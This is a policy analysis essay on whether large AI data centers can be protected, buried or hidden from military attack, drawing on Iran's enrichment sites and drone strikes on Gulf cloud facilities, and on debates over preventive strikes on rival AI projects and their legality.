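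Companies have mostly stayed in the Gulf so far. Doug Madory of the cybersecurity company Infoblox had compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, telling the Wall Street Journal that "if you hit two, you scare the others off." But EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, with some delays. Amazon and Microsoft still planned to open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026. OpenAI had not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus by September, though the war may not be the reason.

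### Drones against buildings, and against training clusters

RUSI identifies the weapons used in the UAE as Shaheds, one-way attack drones that usually cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Two direct hits disabled much of the country's AWS capacity for months. The attack on Fordow took six B-2 bombers and twelve GBU-57s, which can penetrate rock and concrete. That ability would matter only against the rare buried data center.

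Iran may have launched many drones that the UAE shot down, so the attack may have cost more than the price of the drones that hit. Nobody has published how many Iran aimed at the AWS sites. But an attacker who can afford a few hundred drones needs only some of them to get through.

These strikes are weaker evidence about AI training, because they hit cloud sites and Iran did not destroy any large training cluster. AI data centers are usually much bigger, which the Wall Street Journal says makes them easier targets. They are also far more expensive, at an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt. But a larger site may be harder to destroy. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), and a fire in one building could leave nearly all of the campus's chips intact. An attacker might still stop work temporarily by cutting the power or making the site unsafe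 to enter.

The owner of a training cluster also has less to lose in one respect, because a developer that stored its model weights in another country would still have the model after losing every chip in the cluster. The AWS customers who lost data permanently were those with no copy outside the damaged zone or region.

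## Whether a large AI data center can be buried

The drones that hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf could not have damaged a hall deep inside a mountain, and the UAE is now considering building its data centers underground. But Iran's experience suggests that a buried site is still vulnerable through the equipment it has to keep outside. Fordow needed tunnel entrances, air shafts and a power supply. A large AI data center needs far more surface infrastructure, mainly because its chips produce so much heat.

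### Fordow and an AI campus compared

| | Fordow | Largest AI campuses, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 5,000 m² underground | Hundreds of thousands of m², of which the chips may need about 40,000 |
| Power | Probably under 3 MW | About 800 to 1,000 MW for the computers alone |
| Cooling water, if it warms by 10°C | Less than 0.1 m³ per second | 20 to 25 m³ per second |
| Equipment | Some centrifuges of a design from around 1970 | A new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months |
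| Visible from above | Entrances, shafts, a utilities building | Fields of coolers, substations, power lines, sometimes gas turbines |

Floor area is the smaller problem. AI campuses can cover millions of square feet, according to Fortune (2026), but much of that space is not for chips. Chips sit in tall cabinets called racks, and an AI rack can draw over 100 kilowatts, according to the Modern War Institute. Ten thousand such racks would use a gigawatt (1,000 MW). If each rack needed four square meters, including its share of the aisles, they would fit into 40,000 square meters, eight times the floor area of Fordow. Pumps, network equipment and transformers would need more space, but many mines are larger.

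The difference in power is much greater. Holdren puts the power needed to enrich a large reactor's fuel at 1.7 to 2.5 MW, which gives a way to estimate Fordow's use. Such a reactor needs about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, or 146,000 SWU at 7.29 SWU per kilogram, so modern centrifuges use roughly 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per SWU. His higher estimate of Iran's capacity works out at about 5 SWU a year per centrifuge. At that rate, a full Fordow, with 3,000 centrifuges, would have done 15,000 SWU a year using a steady 0.26 MW at most. Actual use would have been higher, because Iran's machines were less efficient than commercial ones and the plant also needed ventilation and chillers, but even ten times as much power would be under 3 MW.

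Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, lists a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects its estimates, which exclude power used for cooling, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even if the New Carlisle figure is too high by that factor, the site would use hundreds of times as much power as Fordow.

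Some published figures are much further off. The Modern War Institute says that training clusters of over 100,000 chips can require 150,000 MW, about 145 times the capacity of New Carlisle. The correct figure is about 150 MW. The chips alone draw about 70 MW for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and the rest of the servers and the network roughly double this (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*).

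### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. To keep the chips from overheating, a buried data center has to move that heat out of the mountain as fast as the chips produce it. The amount of water this takes is:

flow = heat ÷ (heat that a cubic meter of water absorbs per degree × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of water absorbs about 4.18 million joules for each degree Celsius it warms. Removing one gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C therefore takes 1,000 million ÷ (4.18 million × 10), or about 24 cubic meters per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in less than two minutes.

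At two meters per second, the water would need a pipe about four meters across, and another to bring it back. The two would barely fit in one of the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, which are 6 meters wide and 8 meters high. A pipe about 20 centimeters across would have been enough for Fordow. Letting the water warm by 20°C instead of 10°C would halve the flow, but the site would still have to get rid of the same amount of heat.

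Air cannot replace water for cooling, because a cubic meter of air absorbs about 3,500 times less heat than a cubic meter of water. Removing a gigawatt of heat would take more than 80,000 cubic meters of air per second if the air warmed by 10°C. Even with air moving at 10 meters per second, the shaft openings would need a larger total area than Fordow's entire floor.

Storing the heat underground would also be impractical. A day's cooling flow is about two million cubic meters of water. A reservoir 8 meters deep would need about 50 times the area of Fordow to hold it, and the water would be warm after a day.

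The heat therefore has to reach a river, the sea or the open air. Evaporating water would carry it away, but removing a gigawatt of heat this way would take about 35,000 tonnes of water a day, nearly twice what the Modern War Institute says some larger data centers consume. Colossus 2 uses fans and chillers that release the heat into the air. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a history of the site based largely on satellite and drone images, counts 121 chillers in September 2025, enough for about 200 MW of computing. At that rate, a gigawatt would need about 600. The chillers cannot go under rock, because they work by blowing air across hot surfaces.

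Power is a similar problem, because a gigawatt has to arrive on high-voltage lines through substations or come from a power station nearby. Colossus 2 gets much of its power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and has batteries beside the main building. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposed campuses are planned with their own off-grid power supply. This would make them less exposed to failures elsewhere but add another large plant on the surface to protect.

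### What burial would protect

With the chips under rock and the coolers outside, an attacker could shut down the data center without a penetrating bomb. Drones or ordinary missiles could destroy the coolers, the substation or the pipes where they leave the mountain.

The damage would be much less than at Natanz, though. A centrifuge that loses power can shake itself to pieces, but a chip that loses cooling normally shuts down and works again later. Chips and servers usually account for most of the cost of an AI data center, which Epoch puts at $35.8 billion for Colossus 2, so most of the investment would not be lost.

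Colossus 2 also gives some idea of how fast an owner could rebuild. Between September 2025 and June 2026, its cooling capacity grew from enough for 200 MW of computing to enough for about 850 MW, or roughly 70 MW a month. At that pace, an owner who lost everything on the surface would need about 14 months to restore a gigawatt, and could restart some of the chips within weeks. This assumes that suppliers can deliver and that the attacker doesn't return. Further strikes would leave the buried chips intact but idle, like the uranium behind Isfahan's blocked entrances.

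The owner also can't fill the tunnels with earth and wait, as Iran did at Isfahan and Fordow, because training needs people inside. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which unexpected faults interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in line with the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Some faults need only a restart, but technicians often have to unplug and reseat a part or clean an optical cable.

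Sealed computers do have the advantage of failing less often. In an experiment called Project Natick, Microsoft left a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into things. But the capsule held no AI chips, and its servers did not have to work together on one model. Teague and colleagues point out that nitrogen would not prevent optical faults, which are probably the worst problem in a training cluster.

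### Data centers already underground

Most existing underground data centers occupy spaces dug for other purposes. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes a 1943 civil defense bunker about 100 feet (30 meters) under Stockholm, a bunker being converted in Gothenburg, and a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the storage company Iron Mountain keeps documents alongside a data center. He calls such sites an expensive niche. They suit customers who want safe storage. The Boyers mine's steady temperature of 53 to 55°F (12 to 13°C) helps preserve paper and film, but a gigawatt of chips would quickly overwhelm that natural cooling.

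Developers hoped to turn a disused mine in Norway into Europe's largest data center, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication that visited the site.

The closest example of a purpose-built underground AI data center is the one owned by the Chinese internet company Tencent in Guizhou, a mountainous province in the southwest. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* describes more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels inside a hill 100 meters high, with five entrances about 15 meters tall. The tunnels have six times the floor area of Fordow.

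Even so, most of the center is outside the hill. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) says the complex covers about 470,000 square meters and can hold 300,000 servers, 50,000 of them in the tunnels. If each server in the tunnels draws as much power as Natick's did, the underground part uses about 14 MW. At three times that rate, it would use only about 4% as much as New Carlisle.

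Undersea data centers are smaller still. One that opened off Shanghai's coast in May has a planned capacity of 24 MW, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). Teague and colleagues report that it was running at 2.3 MW that month and that part of it is above water. Natick used 0.24 MW.

None of these sites is close in size to the largest AI campuses. They show that companies can run computers in tunnels, but not whether they could cool a gigawatt of computers there.

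### Would it take too long and cost too much?

Hendrycks and his coauthors argue in MAIM that burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building one on the surface and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of the proposal, says that data centers are too large and "heat-emitting" to bury easily, and that defending them would make a developer much less competitive. The essay is right about the heat, but it doesn't estimate the cost or time of burying a data center.

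The claim about time is plausible. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW less than 16 months after land clearing began next to an existing building. Three to five times as long would be about four to six and a half years. Iran had not finished Pickaxe Mountain five years after announcing the project, although a richer country in more of a hurry would presumably dig faster.

The claim about cost is harder to accept if it refers to a single site. A hall of 40,000 square meters and 8 meters high has a volume of 320,000 cubic meters. If access tunnels and machine rooms double this, and each cubic meter costs $5,000 to dig and line, this work would cost $3.2 billion, about 9% of the cost of Colossus 2. For the total, including the data center, to reach $200 billion, each cubic meter would have to cost more than $250,000. A figure in the hundreds of billions makes sense only for several campuses with their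 chips included, and those would be very expensive on the surface too.

Delay would probably hurt a developer more than the expense of digging. The computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If burial tripled a construction time of 15.5 months, the project would finish 31 months later than its rivals. The record capacity would grow about twentyfold in those 31 months if the trend continued. The owner could avoid outdated chips by waiting to buy them until the tunnels were ready, but the pipes and power lines would still be the size that engineers had chosen years before.

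By contrast, the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a sufficiently motivated military project could put hardened data centers underground or in other defensible places. They raise this possibility in a single sentence and do not say how such a site would be cooled.

Governments have paid for this kind of protection before. The United States has had a command center inside a granite mountain in Colorado since 1967, built to keep working after a nuclear attack. Iran dug its sites while under sanctions. A government that expected to need a buried data center could also start digging years before it bought any chips, which would shorten the delay considerably.

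An American data center might not have to be buried as deep as Iran's enrichment sites. It would not face the GBU-57, so a few tens of meters of hard rock might be enough to keep out a rival's conventional bombs.

### Burying only the most important part

Tencent's chief executive said the Guizhou center would store the company's most important data, according to SHINE's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou*. AI developers could also store their model weights underground. Storing weights takes almost no power, so a copy could be kept in any mine, as Iran kept uranium in Isfahan's tunnels.

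They could also bury enough chips to keep using the weights. Teague and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would have been a record in September 2024. It would draw 150 MW and need 3.6 cubic meters of cooling water per second, carried in pipes about one and a half meters across. Engineers could fit these into a mountain far more easily than the pipes for a larger cluster. The coolers would still be outside, but there would be fewer of them to defend, hide or replace. The cluster would fall behind in training new models, but it could run existing ones and do research with them.

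Something like this may especially suit running finished models, which does not require every chip to work on one task. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers for running models that hostile governments might try to steal or tamper with, and says developers could build them now with proven technology. The design is meant to prevent theft and tampering, so it does not solve the problem of bombs. But it suggests that governments may come to treat a small, heavily protected site as separate from the giant campuses where developers train their models.

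### Cheaper protection

Most owners will leave their data centers on the surface, where they can still make an attack harder or recovery faster.

| Measure | What it would reduce | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out coolers and substations | Losses from one hit or one fire | A large salvo, or a cut in a shared power line |
| Blast walls | Damage from fragments and near misses | A direct hit from above |
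| Spare transformers and chillers, stored elsewhere | The wait for replacements | The first shutdown, or repeated attacks |
| Air defense | The number of drones and missiles that arrive | The few that get through, and sabotage from inside |

Spreading equipment out works better for cooling equipment than for chips. Each chiller at Colossus 2 handled about 1.7 MW, so losing ten would have removed about 17 MW of the site's roughly 200 MW of cooling. The chips have to stay close together because copper cables between racks work only up to about 3 meters, and the next layer of optical connections up to about 50 meters, according to Teague and colleagues. As at Natanz, the weak point is equipment that the whole site shares, such as the main substation.

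Walls would have helped in Bahrain, where the drone in March struck close by, but less in the UAE, where the drones hit the buildings. Coolers that need open air cannot sit under a solid roof.

Spare parts are probably the best value. Large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by Quartz (2026). An owner with no spare could wait almost two and a half years for a replacement while tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips sat idle. A spare stored away from the site would cut the wait to the time it takes to move and connect it.

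For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris toured an AI data center with former special forces soldiers, one of whom said that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought it would take six months to a year to get the $2 billion facility running again. The soldiers also said that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack.

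The published report blacks out how the attack would work, so outsiders can't check the estimate. But the estimate is consistent with what happened in the Gulf, where a few drones shut down Amazon's sites for months. Harris and Harris also warn that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could give saboteurs hidden access. If they are right, spares that an American owner stockpiled from the same suppliers might have the same weakness.

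They want to make it hard to disable a data center secretly and cheaply, so that an enemy would have to attack in a way that Washington could trace and punish. They don't think a data center can be made impenetrable. Fear of retaliation probably protects data centers inside the United States or China more than walls would.

### Hiding a data center

Iran tried to keep Natanz and Fordow secret before it relied on their fortifications. An AI developer might similarly prefer hiding a data center from rivals to building one that could survive their bombs.

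Commercial campuses are easy to find because their owners aren't hiding them. Epoch AI starts with company announcements, permits and news reports, then looks at satellite images and often estimates a site's power from its coolers. The method is less reliable for small or secretive sites. For example, *AI data centers updates* records a November 2026 revision that cut Epoch's estimate for a Huawei campus in China from 184 to 170 MW. Epoch looks mainly for sites that will reach about 100 MW, and it says smaller ones are harder to find.

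Teague and colleagues examined whether a country could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They assumed up to 200 MW, spread over 75 to 100 capsules at a depth of about 35 meters. Whether satellites could see the heat depends mostly on the current. The warming at the surface is roughly the heat divided by the amount of water that flows past:

200 million watts ÷ (4 million joules per m³ per degree × 0.3°C × 100 m wide × 10 m deep) = 0.17 meters per second

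Coastal currents are usually faster than that, and any faster current would keep the warming below 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. In a calm lake or inlet, the same calculation for a 150 MW cluster gives 0.7 to 2.4°C of warming, enough to stand out.

Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating listening device might pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But at that range the device would be inside the 22 kilometers of sea that a country controls, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

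A data center on the seabed would be easiest to find during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables, and satellites can track these ships. Repairs would repeatedly bring ships back to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a comparatively unlikely hiding place. A site there would also be vulnerable to sabotage, because it would be hard to prove who was responsible, as it was after explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022.

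They think a country would do better to use a mine, or a building that looks like an ordinary factory, where technicians could make repairs and where deliveries would attract little notice. But they spend only a few sentences on these alternatives and do not estimate how visible the heat would be. On land, no ocean current would dilute it. A 150 MW cluster would warm several cubic meters of water per second by 10°C, or need about 90 chillers like those at Colossus 2. A government could perhaps hide this heat beside a power station or steelworks, which also gives off plenty of heat, but hiding it in an empty valley would be much harder.

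Digging would also leave heaps of rock that satellites would see, as they did at Pickaxe Mountain. A hall of 40,000 square meters and 8 meters high would produce more than 20,000 truckloads, at 15 cubic meters each. Digging at a working mine would be easier to hide, because people expect to see heaps of rock there. Even if a rival noticed the digging, it might not know for years whether the tunnels were for computers, missiles or storage.

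*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factory and later check that they were still where their owners said. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to get better at spreading training over many smaller sites, each of which would be harder to spot.

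Inspectors using this method would not be able to account for chips that factories shipped or smugglers moved before the counting began. The IAEA faced the same kind of problem when it lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops.

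## What the Iranian case is used to argue about AI

Counting chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose, works only if governments let inspectors in. Several writers have asked what a state should do if a rival refuses and keeps building more powerful AI, and some list bombing data centers as an option. Writers in this debate cite Iran as the target of Stuxnet and, since March 2026, as the country that sent drones against Amazon's data centers. The main arguments rely less on the bombing of Fordow, though it looks like the closest precedent.

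### Who proposes attacks on AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for MAIM on what a government would fear as a rival approached superintelligence. The rival could keep control of the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger every country. They argue that the government would rather disable the project than wait for either outcome.

*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks possible attacks by severity, from spying, through hidden sabotage and the theft of model weights, to missile strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. It recommends that governments agree on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centers far from cities and not attacking those that only run consumer services.

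*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, three months before the bombing of Fordow, uses Stuxnet as its model for hidden sabotage. For open force, it cites two Cold War precedents, Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. Neither led to an attack.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, wanted force for a different purpose, to enforce an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. In a March 2023 essay in Time magazine, he argued that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. He called for a ceiling on the computing power used in training, tracking of every AI chip sold and no exceptions for armed forces. If a country outside the ban built a computing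 cluster, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He thought governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

Like the system meant to contain Iran's nuclear program, Yudkowsky's plan would set limits, monitor a scarce material, and keep force in reserve, though he did not cite Iran. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that works out the details. It would require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent and let members act against violators, with military force as a last resort.

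The third proposal concerns China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers what would happen if China were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. He also wants the United States to open diplomatic channels with China and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first.

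The passages that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes are more cautious than the article itself, which gives the impression that Stokes wants the strikes carried out. He prefers cyberattacks to bombing because they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation," and he calls missile and bomb strikes the most dangerous option. At an online event a week after the report came out, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He acknowledged that bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed.

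China's state-run Global Times treated this planning as a threat. Its article *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness." In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall called the idea of bombing data centers irresponsible and said it was taking hold in capitals around the world.

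TechRadar cites Iran as evidence that bombing data centers works, saying that the strikes on Amazon's sites knocked American military capabilities offline. Fortune (2026), however, reported that outsiders did not know whether the attacks had affected any military computing. The strikes certainly disrupted banks and businesses, but that is different from stopping a rival's AI project.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, also treat Iran as an attacker. In their model of competition in AI, each country can add to its own chips, electricity, water and skilled workers or try to reduce the other's. Iran's drones are their example of using direct force to reduce another country's resources. They present this as a framework for future research and do not estimate how well it works.

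### What the critics would do instead

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, doubts that the threat behind MAIM is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He also argues that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

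Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction worked because either side could still retaliate after being hit, whereas MAIM relies on each side being able to strike first and disable the other's project. He expects this to create constant suspicion, in which a misreading could start a war.

He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about those projects, and protect their own facilities by hiding, spreading out, defending and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience. They want the United States to get through the development of AGI without a disaster, whether or not it wins the race.

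The two camps therefore disagree about hardening. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare it to missile defense, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 because a protected country might feel free to attack. They want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centers.

Iran's history partly supports both sides. Barak's fear that Fordow would soon be out of reach created a deadline, as Hendrycks and colleagues would predict, but Israel let it pass. Iran said it had built Fordow because Natanz was under threat, which supports Mazarr's view that threats push a program into hiding. This evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because Mazarr's plan also requires a country that can retaliate after an attack, and Iran had little ability to do so.

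Whether anyone attacks may depend more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes a state start a war to stop a rival from getting stronger. The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND paper on the same question, which concludes that the risk is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Import AI notes that officials need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but convincing them of its importance could make an attack more likely.

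On current evidence, Chinese leaders do not hold those beliefs strongly. Stokes writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden defeat.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to put a number on all this. He breaks MAIM into a chain of claims and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold:

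- China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. The estimates are one researcher's judgment, but the calculation shows how someone can think every step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

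### Comparing Iran's plants with AI projects

Two political similarities make the comparison tempting. Enrichment can serve reactors or bombs, and an AI model can serve businesses or armies, so a rival has to guess what the owner intends. The owner also struggles to make promises a rival would trust. Delaney points out that few promises the United States makes before achieving dominance could bind it afterward, and Israel similarly did not trust Iran's assurances that its program was peaceful.

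The differences are larger.

| | Iran, June 2025 | A leading American or Chinese AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to retaliate | Missiles against Israel and American bases | Nuclear weapons, large conventional forces and cyberattacks |
| Main sites | Three, which outsiders had studied for years | Dozens of large campuses, plus power plants and suppliers |
| Ownership | One government program | In the United States, several competing companies |
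| Measure of progress | Kilograms of uranium and its percentage of uranium-235 | No agreed measure of how dangerous a project is |
| Valuable product | Uranium, which can be in only one place at a time | Weights, which can exist in many copies |
| Agreed rules | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with IAEA inspections | No treaty limiting AI development |

### Retaliation

An attack on China would put American cities at risk, which the bombing of Fordow did not do. Delaney notes that no two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major war directly, and he thinks attacks on American soil would risk fierce retaliation. Limited fighting between such rivals is possible. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025 and then stopped, but they were fighting close to a shared border. A Chinese attack on data centers deep inside the United States would probably need very long-range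 missiles, and American officers could not be sure that the warheads were conventional.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear weapons have never stopped smaller attacks. States already use cyberattacks against each other, and Delaney suggests that China might hire American criminals to cut cables or damage power connections. An attacker could start with such attacks and leave time for negotiation before anyone fired a missile. This is a good reply for smaller attacks, so Stuxnet and the explosions at Natanz in 2020 and 2021 are more useful precedents for a conflict between two nuclear powers than the B-2 raid.

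American computing power is also easier to attack abroad. Attacking the planned campus in Abu Dhabi or TSMC's factories in Taiwan would carry less risk than attacking Texas or Tennessee, though it could still start a war. Delaney adds that strikes inside the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

It is harder to say whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could find every missile submarine or stop incoming missiles. If China expected that, it might take a great risk now rather than be defenseless later. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, because governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks and dozens of warheads would probably survive any attempt. If he is right, each side can wait without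 becoming defenseless, and the case for bombing data centers is much weaker.

### Few sites or many

American bombs and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in one night, but striking the hundreds of targets Mazarr describes would require a war. Delaney reports the counterargument that computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to sabotage.

The two sides are counting different sets of targets. An attacker trying to halt one company's largest training run might have to disable only a few campuses. Setting back a whole country would also mean hitting its other developers' data centers, or the factories that supply them all, and a government could pool the chips that survived. Several American companies are close competitors, so bombing one might only put another in the lead, whereas Iran had no second program to take over.

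Iran had few enrichment sites, yet inspectors still do not know exactly where its third enrichment plant is. A government planning to attack AI projects would have to expect similar gaps in its knowledge, in a country with far more large data centers than Iran had enrichment sites.

### Knowing when to act

The IAEA was able to estimate Iran's stockpile of 60% enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, so governments could argue about a number they all accepted. In September 2012, Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations to show how much 20% enriched uranium he would tolerate. Iran converted part of its 20% stock into oxide and stayed below the amount usually associated with his line, about 250 kg.

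A measurable limit does not always hold. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021 and built up enough for several bombs, but Israel did not attack until more than four years after the enrichment began. The measurements also did not reveal Iran's intentions. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard told Congress that US intelligence did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Israel and the United States attacked three months later.

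AI has no equivalent of the 90% enrichment level that marks weapons-grade uranium. Delaney thinks the most likely warning sign is automated AI research, in which AI systems speed up their own development, but even that would emerge gradually. A developer could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time without ever giving rivals an obvious moment to act.

Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter, as when Russia cannot be sure which aircraft NATO would shoot down, and that an attacker can show where its line is by starting with small attacks. Both replies are plausible for sabotage, which a government can repeat and adjust. They are less reassuring about bombing, where a mistake about the rival's progress could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

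Treaty writers avoid the problem by limiting computing power, which inspectors can count. But negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit as developers found more efficient methods. Stokes recommends tracking performance as well as the inputs to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could check a developer's work on site and report only whether it complied, which would protect the developer's secrets.

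They also claim that the threat of attack gives governments leverage to demand such inspections. The evidence from Iran is mixed. The 2015 deal, with its extensive inspections, came after years of sanctions and Israeli threats, so threats may help to get inspectors in. But because of the 2025 strikes, inspectors lost access to the bombed sites, which mattered most, and have not regained it.

### Weights that can be copied

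Iran may have moved its uranium before the strikes, but it would have needed trucks, special containers and an open tunnel. An AI developer can copy its model's weights electronically. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied in less than an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

The attacker also could not tell whether it had destroyed the last copy of an AI model. Inspectors can check for missing uranium by weighing what a plant receives and comparing it with what the plant holds. That kind of accounting cannot detect a copied file, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

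One answer is that weights are useless without chips, just as Iran's uranium is of little use without centrifuges and a metal plant. Delaney mentions that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. An attack could therefore slow the use of a finished model without destroying the model itself. It would achieve the most before training was complete, although developers save copies of unfinished models too.

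A rival can also copy an AI model's weights instead of bombing the data center, an option Israel never had with Iran's uranium. If China could keep stealing American weights, it might never fall far enough behind to need an attack. Delaney lists this among the reasons to doubt MAIM, and Stokes wants Washington to prepare to steal Chinese weights. For anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fear, however, theft makes matters worse because it gives another government a dangerous system.

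### Preventive force in law

The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs." Many governments accept that a state can also act in self-defense when an attack is about to happen. The traditional test, from an 1840s dispute between the United States and Britain over the steamer *Caroline*, allows this only when the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means." Most governments and international lawyers reject preventive force, which is force against a danger that may develop later.

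Israel claimed self-defense when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. On 19 June 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation of the Charter." The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA but imposed no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, voted for the resolution but said Washington objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her explanation left open whether a later raid might be acceptable.

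The reaction in June 2025 was much more divided. Israel described its campaign as a last chance to stop an existential threat from a country that had fired missiles at it in 2024. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense. Iran's legal position was weaker than Iraq's because the IAEA's board had declared it in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June, the day before the attack.

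Russia and China condemned the strikes. French President Emmanuel Macron said they had no legal basis, although France shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Grossi reminded governments that IAEA members had declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter. The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the strikes, and the United States could have vetoed one.

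When a strike is not condemned, future attackers learn that the diplomatic consequences may be small, at least for a permanent member of the Security Council and its allies. The lack of condemnation does not make the strike lawful, since governments stay quiet for many reasons.

A preventive attack on an AI project would be harder to defend than either raid. The target would be a model that might not exist yet, whose effects nobody can predict with confidence, in a country that had broken no treaty on AI. Even under a treaty like the one Yudkowsky wants, a breach would not by itself permit bombing. The treaty also would not bind countries that stayed out, which are the ones he proposed to strike.

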